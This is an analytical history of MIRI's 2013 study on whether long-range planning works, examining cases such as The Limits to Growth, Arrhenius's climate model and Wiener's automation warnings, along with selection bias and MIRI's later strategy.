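# MIRI's 2013 study "How effectively can we plan for future decades?"

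## What MIRI asked in 2013 and how the study was done

*How effectively can we plan for future decades?* is a short historical study from 2013 on whether people can usefully act now on events decades ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, commissioned it because its own work assumed that they can. MIRI worked on how to make smarter-than-human artificial intelligence turn out well for people, and it expected the decisive events to be at least a few decades off. It wanted to know how far actions taken now could have predictable good effects on those events, and what separates long-range plans that succeed from those that fail.

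Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, did the study with the researcher Jonah Sinick. Muehlhauser set the question and argued with the answers. Sinick read up on the history and reported back by email, having earlier worked in the same way with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Their correspondence, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), runs from 15 June to 14 August 2013.

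### From Aaronson's question to proposition P

The question came from Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was discussing people he called Singulatarians, who expect machines smarter than humans in perhaps 50 to 200 years. He took them more seriously than most academics did, and he thought they were the "scientific conservatives" about what physics allows. But even if the greatest problem facing humanity really is to make such machines friendly to human concerns, he asked, "how on earth should we act on that conclusion" when anyone knows so little about AI? He added that any step might backfire and make an unfriendly AI more likely.

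Muehlhauser wanted to reply, but first he wanted Sinick to "steel-man" the objection, or build the strongest version of it. Aaronson then explained in conversation that his doubt about what to do followed from his forecast that AI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser asked whether the doubt would survive if Aaronson adopted the earlier dates that Muehlhauser had published. Aaronson answered that putting any significant weight on AI within a few decades would almost certainly change his view of the most pressing tasks. This is a little odd, since in his essay he had raised the point as one that might hold "even if one accepts their timescales".

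Muehlhauser kept the stronger version anyway, which was that even if AI has a fair chance of arriving in the second half of this century, no one can know so far in advance what to do about it. Some people did hold this view. When Sinick described the project on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader replied that this "fog of the future" was what kept them from taking MIRI more seriously.

The objection rests on a claim, which Muehlhauser labelled P, that it is very hard to nudge a specific distant event in a good direction through highly targeted actions taken today. He listed three ways such an action could fail. One is that it may have no lasting effect, as when a mathematical result about AI goes unread until somebody rediscovers it. Another is that the result may not apply to the design of the AI that people eventually build. Muehlhauser had reason to worry about this second failure,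 because he guessed in an October 2013 discussion, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), that the easiest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning", very unlike a system that engineers design for safety from the start.

The third way is to backfire. By MIRI's later standards, its own original plan would have backfired if it had worked. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute changed course in about 2003.

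If P is true, targeted interventions lose much of their appeal. MIRI's targeted intervention was Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" research, mathematics meant to make a future AI safe. Broad interventions, such as improving decision-making institutions or teaching people to reason well, would become more appealing because they help with future crises of any kind. MIRI, however, had recently moved toward targeted work. From about 2006 to 2012 it had mostly built communities around existential risk and general problem-solving, which is close to a broad intervention, and in 2013 it turned to technical research.

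Muehlhauser had come to favor that change at the beginning of the year, months before Sinick started reading, so the study was a check on a decision already in effect. In October he gave his reasons: nobody else would do the technical work, some strategic insights come only from trying to build the systems, mathematics attracts abler people and more interest from universities, and other groups had taken over the community-building and rationality training. These reasons are sensible, but none of them is evidence against P.

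P also settles less than it first seems to. The reader worried about the "fog of the future" said that a convincing case for cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% might change their mind. Another reader replied that this standard is absurdly high. Asteroid tracking cost about $100 million and removed, on a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At that price, a cut of nine percentage points would be worth $9 trillion. A targeted action can therefore be worth its cost even if it is very likely to fail, provided it is not about as likely to do harm as good. This makes backfiring the most serious of Muehlhauser's three failures, since the other two only waste effort. The first reader had no more confidence in less targeted measures, such as lobbying for regulation. If the future is that hard to predict, the effects of those measures are too, and P gives no reason to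 prefer them.

### Eleven cases, by email

In his first email, Muehlhauser proposed *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on population and resources, and passed on a paragraph that he and a co-author had cut from an earlier paper. In it, they credited three people with reasoning well about the future: Svante Arrhenius on carbon dioxide and climate, Leo Szilard on keeping his chain-reaction patent from the Nazis, and Norman Rasmussen on reactor accidents. They had cut it because they had no time to check whether they were reading the events correctly, and the study included some of that checking.

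The two men then brainstormed further examples of people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and used the prediction to guide what they did. Sinick posted the list in *"Can we know what to do about AI?": An Introduction* (2013) and asked for additions. It had eleven entries. Besides the four above there were

- Cold War efforts to win decades later, such as more education for gifted children (1950–1980);
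- Norbert Wiener's warnings about artificial intelligence (1960);
- the Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA (1975);
- China's one-child policy (1978);
- a policy think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India (1980);
- two entries without a date, on deliberate long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies and on long-term computer security research.

Readers' suggestions included Albania's bunkers and Constantine's choice of a defensible capital. Sinick's criteria are clearer in his replies than in the post. He wanted speculative predictions and attempts to achieve a specific outcome. He set aside building codes for earthquakes because people have precedents to guide them. He also doubted, though he wasn't sure, that anything as old as Constantinople could be relevant to AI. The reader who had proposed it replied that age should not matter if the question is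 whether our species can carry out long-term plans at all.

From there, Sinick took a quick look at a case and emailed a verdict, and Muehlhauser said whether to dig deeper. The verdicts came in bursts, with four sent in under two and a half hours on 22 June. On 14 August, Sinick closed the remaining items in about half an hour, noting for several that he had not investigated them. Quick looks are risky, as he found when he declared *The Limits to Growth* finished before reading it, then read it at Muehlhauser's urging and reversed his opinion.

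MIRI had committed in advance to publishing the whole exchange with minor edits, as Sinick had done with GiveWell on insecticide-treated nets. This is the best thing about the design, because anyone can see the first impressions, abandoned leads and change of mind that a finished report would normally leave out. On 4 September 2013, after only a few cases, MIRI published the emails with a summary to get feedback on whether the project was worth continuing. It said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its core questions.

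Publishing raw emails also has a drawback, because people write loosely in them. One loose remark, that Wiener had hardly updated his views as evidence came in, got into the summary. In the comments on MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, a reader asked what evidence this referred to. Sinick no longer remembered. His best guess was that he had relied on a general belief that people seldom seek out other perspectives. The reader fairly objected that a project for gathering evidence should not state conclusions that rest on its author's prior beliefs. Sinick replied that checking every statement in such a long exchange would have taken prohibitively long, which excuses making the remark in an email but not repeating it in the summary.

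### Silver, Tetlock, hedgehogs and foxes

The pair chose two books about prediction as background. Sinick read one of them, *The Signal and the Noise* by the election forecaster Nate Silver, and on 1 July he sent chapter-by-chapter notes on it.

Much of what Sinick took from Silver concerns feedback. People predict better where they can quickly test their guesses against results, as weather forecasters and baseball statisticians do. A second lesson was to avoid overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to past data that it captures chance variation along with the real pattern. Sinick's example was earthquake prediction. The Gutenberg–Richter law is a simple rule relating the size of earthquakes to their frequency, so the number of small ones in a region can be used to estimate how often large ones occur. More elaborate models have generally done worse. The third lesson was to average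 forecasts. A pooled forecast beats that of the average individual expert by about 15–20%, and meteorologists similarly improve their forecasts by running their models from many starting conditions and combining the results.

Sinick wrote that the success of weather forecasting had made him more hopeful about predictions several decades out, but he also noted that forecasters have very good feedback loops. Someone planning in 2013 for the 2050s has nothing similar, which is an uncomfortable lesson for MIRI. Silver makes a more encouraging point in his chapter on poker, which is that a modest effort can bring a large gain in accuracy where few people are trying hard. Planning for advanced AI was surely such a field in 2013, though poker players get feedback after each hand.

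The other book was *Expert Political Judgment* by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had measured how accurate political experts are. Tetlock borrowed a contrast from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." A hedgehog forecasts from a single large idea. A fox combines several approaches, changes course readily and tends to speak in probabilities. Tetlock found that foxes forecast better. Sinick called Wiener a hedgehog and concluded that the case supported Tetlock, though he mentioned in his last email that he had not read Tetlock's book. The case illustrates Tetlock's finding but adds almost nothing to the evidence for it, because Sinick applied the idea to one man whose forecast he already considered naive.

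### Do famous cases make a fair sample?

The sharpest criticism came while the study was still under way, from a reader of Sinick's post. The reader argued that many of the cases "are known because of their prescience or impact", so the ratio of successes to failures among them is almost meaningless, though systematic differences between the two groups might still be interesting. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, asked what selection effect the reader had in mind, and added that he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes and failures.

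The reader was right about the ratio, and that matters more than Sinick allowed, because P is essentially a claim about a ratio. "Very hard" means that few attempts succeed, and nobody can tell how few from a list that leaves out the forgotten attempts. Declining to count does not solve the problem either. Comparisons within the list are also unreliable, though both sides assumed they were safe. In an imaginary set of 100 plans, half are prescient and half are influential, with no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations has 25 plans. If people forget the 25 that were neither, the remaining 75 include all the prescient plans, half of which were influential, and only those non-prescient plans that were influential. A historian working from these 75 would conclude that foresight reduces influence, when the pattern comes entirely from which plans people remember.

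Even a skewed list can be useful, since one well-documented success would show that targeted planning can work. If correct predictions are more likely to become famous, as another reader expected, then a poor record even among famous predictions would support P. This second inference is weaker here because Sinick's list also includes predictions known for having failed.

After the September summary, a reader suggested defining a domain and studying every long-term prediction in it, for instance the first 100 studies that a set of keywords brings up in some database. This is the right way to fix the counting problem, and years later Muehlhauser worked on large collections of old forecasts at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. But P is about actions, and most predictions don't lead anyone to act. The same reader also pointed out that people sometimes heed a warning and avoid the danger, which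 makes the warning look false afterwards. Those may be the cases that an organisation like MIRI most needs to understand.

### What became of the research programme

Muehlhauser had said he would develop whatever response seemed reasonable once the objection was in its strongest form. It is unclear whether he published that response or whether the "initial findings" had a direct sequel, though MIRI returned to historical cases at greater length in 2015.

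Meanwhile, MIRI went ahead with its technical programme. According to its *2014 review* (2015), its core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a new research field devoted to the technical challenges of getting good outcomes from advanced AI. MIRI called its main line of theoretical research Agent Foundations, and in 2017 it committed to a second, more engineering-heavy set of ideas. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this second effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and the Agent Foundations team left in mid-2024 to work independently. By December 2025 MIRI was campaigning for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence and supported only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research (MIRI,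 2025).

This is weak evidence for P, since a single programme can fail for many reasons, and MIRI blames the difficulty of the problem and the small progress of the whole field. MIRI also did not switch to the broad interventions that Muehlhauser had named as the alternative, since a treaty to halt one technology is a very targeted action. But MIRI's view of how far away general AI was had changed. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated when general AI would arrive, and the median was nine years. Muehlhauser's P was about events decades away, and by its own estimate MIRI was no longer planning for such an event.

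## The Limits to Growth as a test case

The first case Muehlhauser proposed was *The Limits to Growth*. He asked whether its projections had been roughly right for 30 years, whether anyone had carried out its policy recommendations and, if so, what this had achieved.

The Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, industrialists and officials, asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study where growth in population and industry would lead on a finite planet. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers and sold at least 10 million copies.

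### How World3 produces a collapse

The team's computer model, World3, simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five sectors: population, industrial capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, translated the program line by line and counted about 150 equations. Twelve track stocks, such as people or farmland, and 21 track the flows that increase or reduce those stocks, such as births or erosion. The rest carry information between sectors, for instance from health spending to the death rate.

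Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more goods, some of which are machines for new factories. Deaths and worn-out equipment counteract this growth. As mines run down, it also takes more capital to extract the same amount of metal or fuel, which leaves less to invest.

The "standard run" assumes no major change in people's values or in how the economy works. It starts with enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use, an assumption the team considered optimistic. Population and industry grow until extraction takes so much capital that investment can no longer replace worn-out equipment. Industry then shrinks, and farming and medicine shrink with it because they depend on industrial fertilizer, machinery and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, since many children have yet to become parents, and then falls as the death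 rate climbs.

This overshoot comes from delays. Some carcinogens take 20 years to produce symptoms, so a fast-growing industry can pass the danger point long before anyone notices. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving a car whose brakes respond late, which is safe only at low speed.

They then removed the limits one after another, and each time growth ended before 2100.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
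|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution |
| All of these, with perfect voluntary birth control | Food, resources and pollution together |

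### The chromium calculation

One calculation in the book needs no computer. Suppose a reserve would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r*. If today's annual use counts as one unit, the reserve holds *s* units, and people use up (e^(rT) − 1)/r units in *T* years. Setting the two equal gives a lifetime of

T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

For chromium, *The Limits to Growth* put known reserves at 775 million metric tons and annual mining at 1.85 million, which is about 420 years' supply. Use was growing by 2.6% a year, so *rs* is 0.026 × 420, or 10.92, and the lifetime is ln(11.92)/0.026, or 95.3 years. With five times the reserves, the lifetime is 154.5 years, only 59 years longer. The book gives 95 and 154, so its arithmetic is right.

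However, the growth rate matters about as much as the size of the reserves. Halving it to 1.3% a year would make the original reserves last a little over 143 years, achieving most of the gain from quintupling them.

The same formula gave copper 21 years and petroleum 20. Meadows and colleagues called such figures the "probable lifetime" of a resource if use kept growing at its current rate, and soon added that real availability would depend on much more. Still, a reader of that table could easily think they had predicted that copper would run out by the early 1990s.

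### Sinick changes his mind

On 17 June 2013, without having read the book, Sinick emailed first impressions that he called superficial. The authors seemed to have no strong record of earlier work. Their model seemed to assume that the need for resources grows exponentially while technology adds to the supply only linearly, and this ignored substitution. The economist Julian Simon had argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards people for finding substitutes and so eases the shortage. Sinick also noted that people could have made the same argument about scarcity at many points in history and been wrong. He thought the book was too weak for its record to matter much, and he was not inclined to look into its influence.

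Muehlhauser corrected the premise the next day, pointing out that supply can grow exponentially and still fall behind need, for example if need doubles every 20 years and supply every 40. But he "kind-of" agreed about the influence, and asked for a closer look at the authors' credentials.

Sinick sent that on 22 June. When the book came out, Donella Meadows was about 31, Dennis Meadows about 30 and Jørgen Randers about 27. Randers and the fourth author, William Behrens, had not finished their doctorates. Sinick said he would not expect such a young team to predict the future well, "even if they were the smartest people who I know". He concluded that the project had been doomed from the start and declared the investigation complete. He also counted the result as evidence against MIRI, whose own team was young and inexperienced.

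Less than four hours later Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had missed the mark, and whether the authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Until someone checked, he wrote, "we can't update". He was right. Age and credentials are useful for judging a forecast when there is nothing better to go on, but here anyone could read the book and compare it with 40 years of history.

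Sinick still took two weeks to change his mind. On 24 June he browsed a synopsis of the authors' 30-year update and thought their evidence looked cherry-picked. The next day he put the case aside. On 7 July he reported that he had read most of the original book and that his impression was now "very different". He had found careful, conditional claims and a long discussion of substitution, and he thought critics and admirers had both misrepresented the book. He repeated this publicly in *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material*.

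### What the authors actually claimed

Sinick's second opinion is much better than his first, but it is too generous. He wrote that *The Limits to Growth* made "very few, if any, strong claims", the main one being that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. The authors did insist that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and they thought the model valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. But their first conclusion was that the world would reach the limits by 2072, earlier than Sinick's date, if trends continued, and that "the most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. Elsewhere they wrote that without major change growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

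*The Limits to Growth* also sets a looser condition for collapse than the one Sinick reported. It argues that collapse follows even after "any number of technological changes", as long as nobody deliberately limits growth.

Sinick was right to withdraw his charge about substitution. *The Limits to Growth* addresses substitution more directly before the chapter he cited, in a second chromium simulation that includes prices. As costs rise, buyers use less chromium and switch to other metals, until 60% of the original uses have moved to a substitute. Mining lasts 125 years in this run, and doubling the reserves adds only 20.

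The chapter Sinick cited mostly argues instead that pollution would stop industrial growth even if resources were unlimited. It also argues that cleanup gets steeply more expensive as more waste is removed. At one sugar plant, removing waste cost under $1 a pound for the first 30% and $60 a pound at 95%. But Meadows and colleagues admitted that pollution was the part of their model they understood least. They estimated that 7 billion people living like Americans would produce at least ten times the pollution of their day, asked whether nature could absorb it, and answered, "We have no idea." If they had no idea, they could not know that pollution would stop growth once substitution had solved scarcity.

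Sinick's least accurate statement is that the authors "don't make policy recommendations." They recommended an end to growth in population and capital, but left open how governments should bring it about. They also tested policies in detail. In one model run, births equal deaths from 1975, investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990, and resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 values. The simulated world stabilizes with an average income about half that of Americans at the time. They called the rule on births an experimental device and said they knew very little about practical steps, but they also wrote that "the general direction for action is obvious" and asked for a program of action alongside further study. In its commentary at the back of the book, the Club of Rome called for significant redirection within the decade.

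Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who built the model's prototype, was more specific. According to Hayes, he advised a congressional committee in the 1970s to reduce investment in industry and food production to slow population growth.

### The economists and the defenders

Simon's argument was one of several objections. The economist William Nordhaus titled his 1973 review of Forrester's prototype "measurements without data". World3 needs more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them uncertain, and Hayes notes that the team did no statistical analysis of the errors. The model also lumps coal, iron and diamonds together as "resource units". Some critics thought it too crude, and others thought it needlessly elaborate if the point was only that exponential growth cannot last forever.

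A short 1973 critique, also titled *The Limits to Growth*, survives in the computer files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, who probably wrote it. It accepts that the model's conclusions follow from its assumptions but objects that the model leaves out demand. A hungry man eating soup would die if he ate for ten more hours, but nobody needs to tell him to stop now, because he will stop when he is full.

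In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) defend the book by arguing that many critics pick a single scenario and read it as an exact prediction, whereas the book's point was that there are many limits and that overshoot persists when the assumptions change. This is a good answer to anyone who says the book predicted collapse by 2000, which it did not, but a poor answer to Simon. In the 1972 runs, the cuts in resource use and pollution happen only once, in 1975. A fourfold improvement cancels two doublings of output, after which growth overtakes it. Simon's side expected technology to keep improving, and if it improves as fast as output grows, the outcome can be different. The 2005 version of World3 partly meets this objection by adding a sector for adaptive technology.

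### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner compared the original scenarios with 30 years of data in 2008 and found that the standard run fitted best. He found the same in 2012 with 40 years of data.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used the newer version of the model and got a different ranking of scenarios. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, Herrington gathered real-world data for ten variables, including fertility, food, industrial output and ecological footprint, and measured how far each was from its path in four scenarios. The two closest were the run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and a "comprehensive technology" run, which ends in a moderate decline. The standard run ranked third, and a deliberately stabilized world fitted worst, though often not by much. Herrington could not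 say which of the two leading scenarios the world was following, because they diverge mainly after 2020.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself. They used a program to vary 35 parameters, one at a time over many rounds, to bring World3 closer to eight data series covering up to 50 years. They measured error as the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. The weighted total fell 18%, from 0.3318 for the standard run to 0.2719. The adjusted model still shows overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, with most peaks higher and a few years later than before.

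The total combines very different results for individual variables. Population fits very well, with an error of about 0.02, and the error for industrial output fell from 0.81 to 0.47. But food, resources and human welfare all fit worse than in the standard run, and the error for welfare doubled. The comparison for food uses yearly growth rates, so its error of 1.11 means the model typically misses by more than the average growth rate. The rankings also depend on the measure used. The standard run fits better than the doubled-resources run on this measure, the reverse of Herrington's order.

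The collapse in the adjusted model is also not new evidence for a collapse. The program changed the numbers in World3 but kept its structure, which produced overshoot in every 1972 run without deliberate limits on growth.

The newest check is informal. The blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* reran the adjusted model with figures up to 2025. The blogger suspected that Nebel's group had used questionable economic data, and asked why a program that matched reality until about 2019 should no longer be correct in 2025.

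### Why a good fit so far means little

Chromium illustrates a simple answer to the blogger's question. If use grows by 2.6% a year, annual use follows the same curve whether the world has 775 million tons or five times as much, until the smaller stock runs out in year 95. Someone who checked the smaller estimate in year 50 would find a perfect fit but still couldn't tell which estimate was correct.

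World3's scenarios have the same problem in a milder form. They share a long period of growth, and the team had already checked that the model roughly matched history from 1900 to 1970. Continued growth after 1970 was likely under collapse, gentle decline or Simon's view of the world, so observing it hardly favors any of them. Vipul Naik, whom Sinick consulted, similarly argued in June 2013 that early success is not a strong reason to trust a model, because models are generally designed to do well in the near term and their bold predictions may be about later periods. He would have been more impressed by a model whose predictions got better with time.

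Misses are also easy to explain away. Persistent pollution is now well below the standard run, which looks like evidence against the model, but a commentator at Resilience took it to mean that the delays are longer than the 1972 team assumed and the worst is still to come. That may be so, but anyone who accepts this explanation should say what level of pollution, by what year, would count against the model. According to Nebel and colleagues, the standard run should peak at about the present, so the next ten years will test the model better than the last fifty have.

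### What the case says about planning

Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis in *The Limits to Growth* had been right, but Sinick reported only that it had been done carefully. A careful analysis can still be wrong. The book's conditional projection is also very hard to refute, because if people change course the condition fails, and if they don't, the hundred-year period still doesn't end until 2072. The book has survived so far partly because it has faced few tests that it could have failed. This record doesn't justify its reputation as a failed prophecy, but it doesn't make the book a successful long-range forecast either.

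The argument for acting early is the part most relevant to MIRI. The Limits to Growth simulates the same stabilizing policies starting in 1975 and in 2000. With the later start, food and resources run short before 2100, because the extra 25 years of growth use up about as much as the 1975 run does in 125 years. Sinick saw a resemblance to AI risk, another unprecedented threat that could arrive with little notice. But the benefit of acting early has been shown only in the model, and it depends on the model's account of the turning point, which nobody has been able to check.

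The case is even weaker evidence about proposition P, the claim that targeted interventions can hardly steer distant events. Ending growth everywhere is far from a targeted intervention, and governments did not adopt the plan. The book may have had smaller effects, good or bad, on population programs, environmental law or research. Muehlhauser's second and third questions were about such effects. On 7 July Sinick promised to spend a little time on these questions, and he later asked his readers for references. He reported no findings on the subject in his remaining emails to Muehlhauser.

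## Arrhenius, Wiener, Szilard and the other historical cases

Sinick wrote up two of the remaining cases for LessWrong, Svante Arrhenius on the climate and Norbert Wiener on automation. In 2015, MIRI returned to two others, Leo Szilard's patent and the Asilomar conference.

### Arrhenius's model of the climate

Arrhenius, a Swedish physicist and chemist, wanted to explain the ice ages. He suspected that changes in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air had caused them. To check this, he needed to know how much heat the gas absorbs across the whole depth of the atmosphere, which no laboratory could measure. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford 1997) explains that he worked it out from an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the moon. The moon's rays cross more air when it is low in the sky, so comparing measurements taken at different heights shows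 how absorption grows with the amount of gas. The project took about a year and between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations.

Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), summed up the results in a rule. When carbon dioxide grows by repeated multiplication, temperature grows by repeated addition. Raising the gas to 1.5 times its level warms the ground by about 3.4 °C, and another 3.4 °C takes another multiplication by 1.5, to 2.25 times the original level. In modern notation,

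ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the old concentration, C is the new one and S is the warming from one doubling. Going from two units of gas to four therefore warms the planet only as much as going from one to two. This happens because carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so extra gas works mostly at the edges of that band.

In Arrhenius's table, S is about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C in the far north. Distillations' *Future Calculations* gives the range in current models as 5.5–9 °F, or about 3–5 °C. Muehlhauser's cut paragraph credited Arrhenius with coming within 2 °C, which is fair for most of that range. His later figures were closer. According to Crawford, he gave 3–4 °C in a popular lecture in 1896 and 4 °C in a 1908 book.

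Arrhenius's estimate is impressive for a calculation done by hand, but it involved some luck. The moon data covered only the smaller changes in his table, and he extrapolated to get the figure for a doubling. Carbon dioxide hasn't doubled yet, so his figure can be compared only with later calculations.

It was also hard to know at the time that Arrhenius was right. The physicist Knut Ångström severely criticized his data and published measurements suggesting that more carbon dioxide would make no difference. Sinick was inclined to discount Ångström heavily because Arrhenius seemed the more accomplished scientist, the same shortcut that had misled him about *The Limits to Growth*. But Ångström was an expert on this kind of measurement, so an outsider in 1900 could reasonably have sided with him.

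### How good physics could have led to bad advice

Arrhenius's first mistake was to underestimate how fast carbon dioxide would accumulate. His colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated that the world's coal burning, then 500 million tons a year, increased the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about a thousandth annually. Arrhenius reckoned that the oceans would absorb five sixths of any addition. At that rate a doubling would take 6,000 years. His own estimate seems to have been 3,000 years, or 500 without oceans. (Crawford gives these figures the other way round, which must be a slip, since absorption by the oceans delays a doubling.) So he was allowing for coal use to average only about twice its 1890s level.

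If emissions grow by 2% a year, the formula for the lifetime of chromium reserves gives ln(0.02 × 6,000 + 1)/0.02, or about 240 years, instead of the 6,000.

His second mistake was thinking warming would do good. In the lecture he looked forward to descendants living "under a warmer sky", and in 1908 he promised "more equable and better climates" and much larger harvests. Most people ignored the forecast, but Muehlhauser and Sinick noted that if people had believed it and burned more coal to benefit humanity, they would have done more harm than good.

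Burning extra coal to improve the climate would have been more harmful because Arrhenius's physics was accurate. If carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature, the plan would only have wasted coal. Deciding what to do about the climate in 1896 required the physics, a forecast of industry and a judgement about human welfare, and a mistake about welfare was enough to turn a correct model into a reason for doing damage. This is the study's clearest example of a targeted intervention backfiring, but it is hypothetical, since Arrhenius was explaining the distant past and nobody acted on his remarks about the future.

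Several readers thought Sinick was too hard on Arrhenius. He lived in a cold country not long after the Little Ice Age, and the lands around the North Atlantic had suffered from centuries of cooling, so they thought it was reasonable for him to expect some warming to help. One of them added that temperatures in the medieval warm period and the Little Ice Age had differed by less than 1 °C, which made that history a poor guide to a rise several times larger, but that Arrhenius probably lacked data precise enough to know this.

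His first mistake also makes the second more forgivable. A rise of 3–4 °C over 3,000 years is little more than 0.1 °C a century, which farmers could adapt to without noticing. This defense of Arrhenius doesn't weaken proposition P, because if his judgement was reasonable and the advice would have done harm anyway, later planners can't avoid similar mistakes just by taking more care.

### Wiener and mass unemployment

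Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1947 he warned of a second industrial revolution that would devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions. He said that unless society prepared, the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke" by comparison.

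Wiener wondered whether he had a duty to prioritize this warning over his other work, and he took it to the labor unions. Union leaders showed little interest in the mid-1940s. In 1949 he reached Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, who was more receptive, but the coordinated planning Wiener wanted never happened.

In the post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Sinick concluded that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, which started in the 1960s. But overall unemployment rose only from around 6% when Wiener was writing to around 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Great Depression. Sinick explained this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so that 30 units of labor make ten of each. If automation halves the labor needed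 for a hot dog, the same 30 units can make 15 of each. Some workers switch from making hot dogs to making buns, everyone has more to eat, and nobody is left unemployed.

Sinick thought Wiener had relied on one relatively strong argument when he should have used many weak ones. Wiener argued that if machines do the work of low-skilled people, employers will dismiss those workers, who will be left without jobs. Such an argument can seem conclusive and still be wrong because it leaves something out. Sinick thought Wiener should have given more weight to conventional wisdom, tried to find out why others weren't worried, and studied how earlier inventions had affected employment. None of these would have settled the question alone, but each would have suggested that Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust. Sinick also counted Wiener among Tetlock's hedgehogs because he relied on a single strong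 argument.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong writer, consulted Wiener's own texts and found a different forecast, with no date that he could identify. Wiener had asked what would happen "taking the second revolution as accomplished", which Wei Dai took to mean once machines could do any job that a person of average intelligence can do. If such machines also cost less to run than a worker's minimum wage, a great many people would clearly be out of work, and no market adjustment would prevent it. If Wiener did expect this soon, he was wrong about the speed of AI progress, not about economics.

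Wei Dai, the reader who had asked for evidence that Wiener hardly updated his views, also doubted that Wiener had done much "networking", since Wei Dai could find only a few letters to two or three union officials. Wiener died in 1964, so he had less than two decades to update his views. His 1960 article on the social consequences of the new machines didn't mention unemployment, which, if anything, suggests he had become less worried.

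Sinick agreed that Wiener's later writings were about general AI, and he no longer necessarily stood by the remark about updating. He had relied mainly on one recent article about Wiener and had not looked further because he thought the case had little relevance. But he maintained that the early writings were about narrower machines, since Wiener seemed to expect highly able people to keep their jobs. He also thought the dispute made little difference, because the case did not show that predictions about AI are impossible, whether Wiener was wrong because of a bad method or wasn't wrong at all.

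Wei Dai had the stronger argument. The hot dog example works only if the displaced workers can still make something, such as buns, more cheaply than a machine can. Wiener's forecast rules that out because it is conditional on machines that can do everything an average worker does. No such machine existed by 2013, so the low unemployment up to then could not refute the forecast. The unemployment figures test it only if Wiener meant much simpler machines, as Sinick believed he did in his early writings.

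The unemployment rate is also a poor measure, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. One reader pointed out that the share of American men in the labor force fell from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. Sinick attributed this to longer education, longer lives, the recession and more women working, any of which could lower the figure without automation.

Sinick was right that we can learn little from Wiener's case about whether people can predict AI, but we can learn a bit more about whether they can act on a prediction. Wiener's letters to the unions couldn't have done any good if he was wrong, and even if he was right but many decades early, they had no lasting effect, which was one of the ways Muehlhauser had said a targeted intervention could fail.

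### Four cases that went no further

**Rasmussen's reactor study.** In 1975 a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that nuclear power plants would have one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 2.5%, so the accident is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it. The study also hadn't covered reactors of the Three Mile Island type. Muehlhauser's paragraph had credited Rasmussen with foreseeing several details of that accident. Sinick mentioned a different warning, about tidal waves, that seemed to anticipate the 2011 disaster in Japan, but he noted that anyone can find a lucky guess in a 21-volume report.

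He set the case aside because people were already worried about reactors, the subject was highly specialized, and the study contained many small predictions instead of a few important ones. The last reason is odd, because many small numerical predictions are much easier to check than a single sweeping one.

During the Cold War, governments paid for education and research partly to help them win it decades later. Sinick thought the spending had probably done a lot of good, but he saw no way to connect any particular program with the war's outcome.

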